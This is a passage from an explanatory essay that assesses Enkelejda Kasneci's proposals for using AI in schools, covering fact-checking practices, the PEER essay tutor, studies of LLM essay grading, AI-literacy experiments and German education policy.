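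This was a lesson rather than a controlled experiment, and students taught by a teacher or a textbook might also have failed the second problem, since it needed a different formula. But almost all of the first answers were correct, so false information probably does not explain the failures. The students had not learned enough to handle a change in the problem, and their correct answers had given them little reason to suspect that they hadn't.

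Noticing an error can prompt students to think. *When LLMs Hallucinate* reports a trial in which learners received faulty feedback from a maths tutoring system. Even those whose feedback was always wrong learned something, apparently because they noticed the mistakes and spent more time on the feedback. Learners who already knew more were better at recognising that it was wrong. Students who can safely accept every answer have less need to work through any of them, though that is no reason to prefer an inaccurate tutor.

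## What Kasneci proposes and whether it works

### Four practices for the classroom

Kasneci recommends four practices for using AI in class. Two are in the 2023 commentary, and the other two are clearest in the 2026 *didacta* interview.

Kasneci and colleagues first propose checking what the model says against books, articles and other authoritative sources. In section 4.11 they say that schools need to teach students how to investigate and corroborate information. A history teacher could print out ChatGPT's account of the German hyperinflation of 1923, give each pupil one claim from it, and ask them to look for that claim in the textbook and one other source. The pupils would learn which claims the sources support and how long it takes to check them.

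The time needed for fact-checking is an obstacle, because a student who looks up every sentence from ChatGPT may save no time over starting with a book. In section 4.10, Kasneci and her co-authors call for fact-checking protocols but don't describe one, so teachers have to decide which claims are worth checking.

In her February 2023 interview, also published as *Position paper on ChatGPT outlines opportunities for schools and universities*, Kasneci compared this checking to what children had to learn when Wikipedia was new. The comparison only partly holds, because ChatGPT may give two pupils different answers and sometimes invents its references. A Wikipedia article lists its sources and looks the same to everyone, so a teacher can read what the pupil read.

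The second practice is to use the model for hypotheses and perspectives, not just answers. If one bowl of bread dough has failed to rise, a science class could ask ChatGPT for possible causes and then work out how to test each one. The pupils would still have to decide which cause is right, but they would get less practice in thinking of causes. A teacher who wants them to learn that should have them write their own list first.

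The third is to learn the basic skill first and bring in AI later. According to the TUM Center for Educational Technologies, Kasneci recommends using AI after the initial learning, for revision, comparison, explanation, feedback and reflection, and not as a shortcut at the start. Students could plan and draft an essay by hand, ask the AI where the argument is weakest, and then rewrite that part themselves.

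This is her most direct answer to skill skipping, but the experiments don't settle whether the order matters. In the trial at 19 universities, most instructors made students attempt a problem before getting an answer, and the students learned more. In Fischer, Rau and Rilke's experiment, students who had to read alone first did worse. Reading a text alone isn't the same as mastering a skill, so that result doesn't refute Kasneci, but it suggests that delay alone doesn't help. She also doesn't say how much a student must know before AI becomes helpful, and a strict rule would make the weakest students wait longest for help.

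The fourth practice is to use tools designed for learning. A maths class might use a tutor that asks for the pupil's next step and gives a hint if it is wrong. The version of GPT-4 that did no detectable harm in Bastani's experiment worked this way. Companies have since added learning modes to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude that emphasise guiding questions, as Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) note in *Designing Against Deskilling*. The paper also cites evidence that withholding answers can discourage weaker learners, and that people get around such restrictions when an ordinary chatbot is available, as one nearly always is at home.

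### Exams, early lessons and teacher training

Kasneci remarks that we learn something about an exam when a program can answer it. This is a fair criticism of exams that only ask students to reproduce a textbook. But a calculator can pass an arithmetic test, and children still need to learn arithmetic. A chatbot's success shows that a machine can do the task, but not whether students should be able to do it too. As models improve, more and more good exams will fail Kasneci's standard along with the bad ones.

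One response is to expressly allow students to use AI in exams. In November 2026, senior education officials from the German states approved recommendations for vocational schools that include such exams, according to Deutscher Bildungsserver's *Berufliche Schulen sollen zu Innovationstreibern für digitales und KI-gestütztes Lernen werden*. These exams can show how well students work with AI but not what they have learned to do alone, so schools worried about deskilling will also need supervised exams without AI.

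Kasneci wants AI literacy lessons to start early, ideally by secondary school, and to suit the children's age. She also wants continuing training for teachers, because the technology changes too fast for a university course to last a whole career. According to the TUM Center for Educational Technologies, she wants teachers to experiment with the tools and help develop them. In section 4.5 of the commentary, Kasneci and colleagues had already suggested guidance based on real cases, free teaching materials and networks in which teachers share what has worked.

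Section 4.4 of the commentary warns that teachers can also rely too much on AI. News4teachers' *KI im Schulalltag* (2026) reports that some teachers in Germany already let AI award grades without checking them.

### PEER

PEER, the essay tutor that Kasneci's group launched in February 2023, is a good example of a tool designed for learning. It also fits her advice to write first and ask for feedback later, although it came out three years before the *didacta* interview. Seßler, Xiang and colleagues, including Kasneci, describe it in a paper also titled *PEER*.

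A student enters the title or topic of her essay, the type of essay, her school year and her type of school, then types in the text or uploads a photo of it. PEER uses all this to prompt a language model to analyse the essay and respond as a teacher would. The student gets two different pieces of feedback, each with suggestions for improvement, and can mark the one she finds more useful. She can then revise the essay and ask for feedback again as often as she likes. The feedback is meant to be encouraging, and the website even shows it in green instead of red.

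The two responses come from differently worded instructions, which PEER ranks with the Elo system used in chess. When a student prefers one response, its instruction gains points and the other loses points. Instructions with more points are more likely to be used next time. The best results came from telling the model to act as a friendly teacher and giving it information about the type of essay.

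This is a clever way to improve a tool without a large collection of marked essays. But students choose the feedback they like, which may not be the feedback that teaches them most. A student may prefer a kind remark about her introduction to a request that she rebuild her argument. PEER also can't ensure that she has learned to write first, since she could paste in an essay by ChatGPT and have PEER improve it.

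By the time the paper appeared, students had uploaded more than 4,000 essays to PEER, and argumentative essays were the most common type. Teachers who tried it praised its speed and respectful tone, but found some of its advice too general, such as "use more adjectives", and noticed occasional grammar mistakes in the feedback. Seßler and colleagues did not measure whether PEER affected learning, and were still planning a larger user study. The number of essays shows demand for such a tool, but not that students write better after using it.

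A later study by Kasneci's group suggests where feedback from a language model is likely to be weak. *AI as Essay Grader* (TUM Center for Educational Technologies, 2025) compared 37 teachers' ratings of 20 real German student essays on ten criteria with those of five models. The models often agreed with the teachers about spelling, punctuation and expression. They had more trouble with structure, plot logic and the quality of the main part, and they marked more generously overall. Teachers paid particular attention to the plot and the main part, whereas GPT-4 tended to reward polished language and neat formatting.

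GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also tended to give an essay similar scores on every criterion, so a student with excellent spelling and a muddled plot might not find out about the plot. This matters for critical thinking because the reasoning in an essay is part of its content. However, the study tested grades rather than PEER's written comments, and plot logic is less relevant to the argumentative essays that PEER's users mostly upload. All five models are now old. The newest, OpenAI's o1, already distinguished better between criteria, so current models may do better still.

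### Testing AI literacy

Kasneci's call for AI literacy assumes that students who know how models fail will use them more carefully. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested this with 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. They randomly assigned the students to read either a short introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that explained that ChatGPT predicts words, showed examples of its mistakes and warned that it sounds confident even when wrong. Students took about four minutes to read the longer text.

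The students then solved eight maths puzzles meant for pupils four or five years younger. With each puzzle they saw a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, which was wrong half the time, and decided whether to use it. Those who had read the longer text accepted 48.7 percent of the wrong solutions, compared with 55.9 percent in the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also rejected 36.8 percent of the correct solutions, compared with 19.1 percent, a statistically significant difference.

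Overall, the students with the longer text made the right decision about ChatGPT's advice in roughly 57 percent of cases, and the others in 62 or 63 percent. The text seems to have made students more suspicious without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Puppart and Aru doubt that general suspicion explains the result, because it should also have led students to reject more wrong answers. But the students did reject somewhat more of them, and the sample is too small to say whether that was chance. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the text's effect on the acceptance of wrong answers could be anywhere from a reduction of 27 percentage points to an increase of 13.

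The longer text also advised students to verify facts in other sources, but that is little help with a puzzle about how many people hugged each other at a meeting, where students had to work through the solution themselves. Students who spent longer on the wrong solutions accepted fewer of them, but reading the text did not make students spend longer.

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. The pupils, aged 13 to 15, learned how language models work and why they make mistakes, and discussed the faults in some answers as a class. In small groups, they then predicted whether a model would answer a question well, asked it, judged the answer and improved the question if necessary.

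Two days later, 76 pupils from the workshop and 40 who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a question for each problem, but half of the suggestions left out important information and were likely to produce a poor answer. After using one of these, the workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59.2 percent of the time, compared with 27.9 percent for the others. The workshop pupils were also better at judging whether an answer was correct. Their final solutions scored an average of 11.38 out of 20, compared with 10.29 for the others.

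The researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable, not at random, and didn't measure the pupils' ability in science beforehand. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. If they were less keen than the rest, their absence made the workshop look better than it was. The pupils also had the chatbot throughout, so the test can't show whether they learned any science.

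Several things could explain why the workshop seemed to work better than the text. It lasted about 30 times as long, and the French pupils practised what they were supposed to do later, while the Estonians only read about it. The tasks also differed. A pupil can often see that an answer is too vague and ask for more without knowing the right answer. The Estonian students couldn't ask ChatGPT anything and could confidently reject a wrong solution only if they could find the mistake, so a workshop on asking better questions might not have helped them much.

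Kasneci first asks students to check a model's claims against outside sources, but neither experiment tested this. Clerc and colleagues explicitly left it out of both the workshop and the measurements. It needs its own test because having sources is not enough. Tiffany Li's participants had them and still reported few of the chatbot's errors. A useful experiment would teach one group of pupils how to check claims against sources, give everyone the same books and count the false claims each group finds.

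Questionnaires would be a poor substitute. In the French study, pupils' answers about their understanding and use of AI didn't reliably predict their behaviour or performance. The Estonian students who read the longer text felt better informed about how to use ChatGPT wisely, but their use of it didn't improve.

### Feedback on one's own AI use

A student may know that ready answers are bad for her learning and still ask for one when she is tired. Maier and colleagues tried to influence that decision directly in an August 2026 experiment with 704 British adults. Participants practised fractions, most of them with an AI assistant that gave guidance by default and complete answers on request. After each exercise, some got feedback on how they had used the assistant, what this meant for their practice and what to watch for next. Psychologists call such feedback metacognitive because it is about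 people's awareness of their own thinking.

Participants who had the assistant but no feedback asked for the complete answer in 18 percent of the exercises and got 62 percent of the questions right in a later test without AI. Those who got only the feedback asked for complete answers in 13 percent of the exercises and got 67 percent right. Across all groups, feedback cut the odds of asking for a complete answer roughly in half. The researchers also awarded more points to some participants for using less help, but found no evidence that this changed either result.

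People who had practised without AI got 65 percent right, so the feedback seems to have prevented a small loss rather than made the assistant a much better teacher. The test also came straight after the practice, and paid adults may take such messages more seriously than a 14-year-old with homework due the next day. The approach is still promising for schools because it doesn't require a ban and reminds students while they are deciding how much to do themselves. PEER could similarly show students how much of their revision came from its suggestions.

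### AI competence as a school goal

German schools now have an official version of the goal Kasneci has been arguing for. In October 2026, the states' education ministers added AI to their framework for digital education, bildungsklick reported. They kept its six areas of competence but extended them to include judging AI-generated content and its biases, openness about using AI, data protection and deepfakes. They also promised teachers practical support. Anna Stolz, the Bavarian minister who chairs their conference, said it was crucial that pupils actually acquire these abilities in class. The ministers' aims overlap with Kasneci's, but they did not necessarily take them from her.

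News4teachers' *Alle reden über mehr "KI-Kompetenz" in der Schule* (2026) reported in August that an education researcher considered the concept of AI competence problematic. It is arguably doubtful as a goal in its own right, because a pupil needs to know some history to notice that ChatGPT has misstated the causes of the First World War. If she knows only that the model predicts words, she can infer that it could be wrong, but not where. The Estonian experiment fits this objection, since the students learned about ChatGPT and still couldn't reliably tell its good solutions from its bad ones. AI lessons could also take time from the subjects that pupils need to judge ChatGPT's answers.

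The best reply is that pupils need both kinds of knowledge. A pupil who knows some history but believes that ChatGPT looks up its answers in a database has little reason to check them. No other subject is likely to teach her certain things about AI, such as why a model can answer the same question differently twice. In *KI-Bildung! Sechs Thesen zum Verhältnis von Künstlicher Intelligenz, Bildung und Gesellschaft*, Berges, Eickhoff-Schachtebeck and colleagues (2025) call for broader changes to education in response to AI, including demystification.

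The objection is therefore strongest against separate lessons about AI that pupils never apply to anything, and much weaker against a history teacher who has pupils check ChatGPT's account of a period they have just studied. This exercise would also follow Kasneci's advice to build basic knowledge first, and the ministers left room for it by adding AI to the existing areas of competence instead of creating a seventh.
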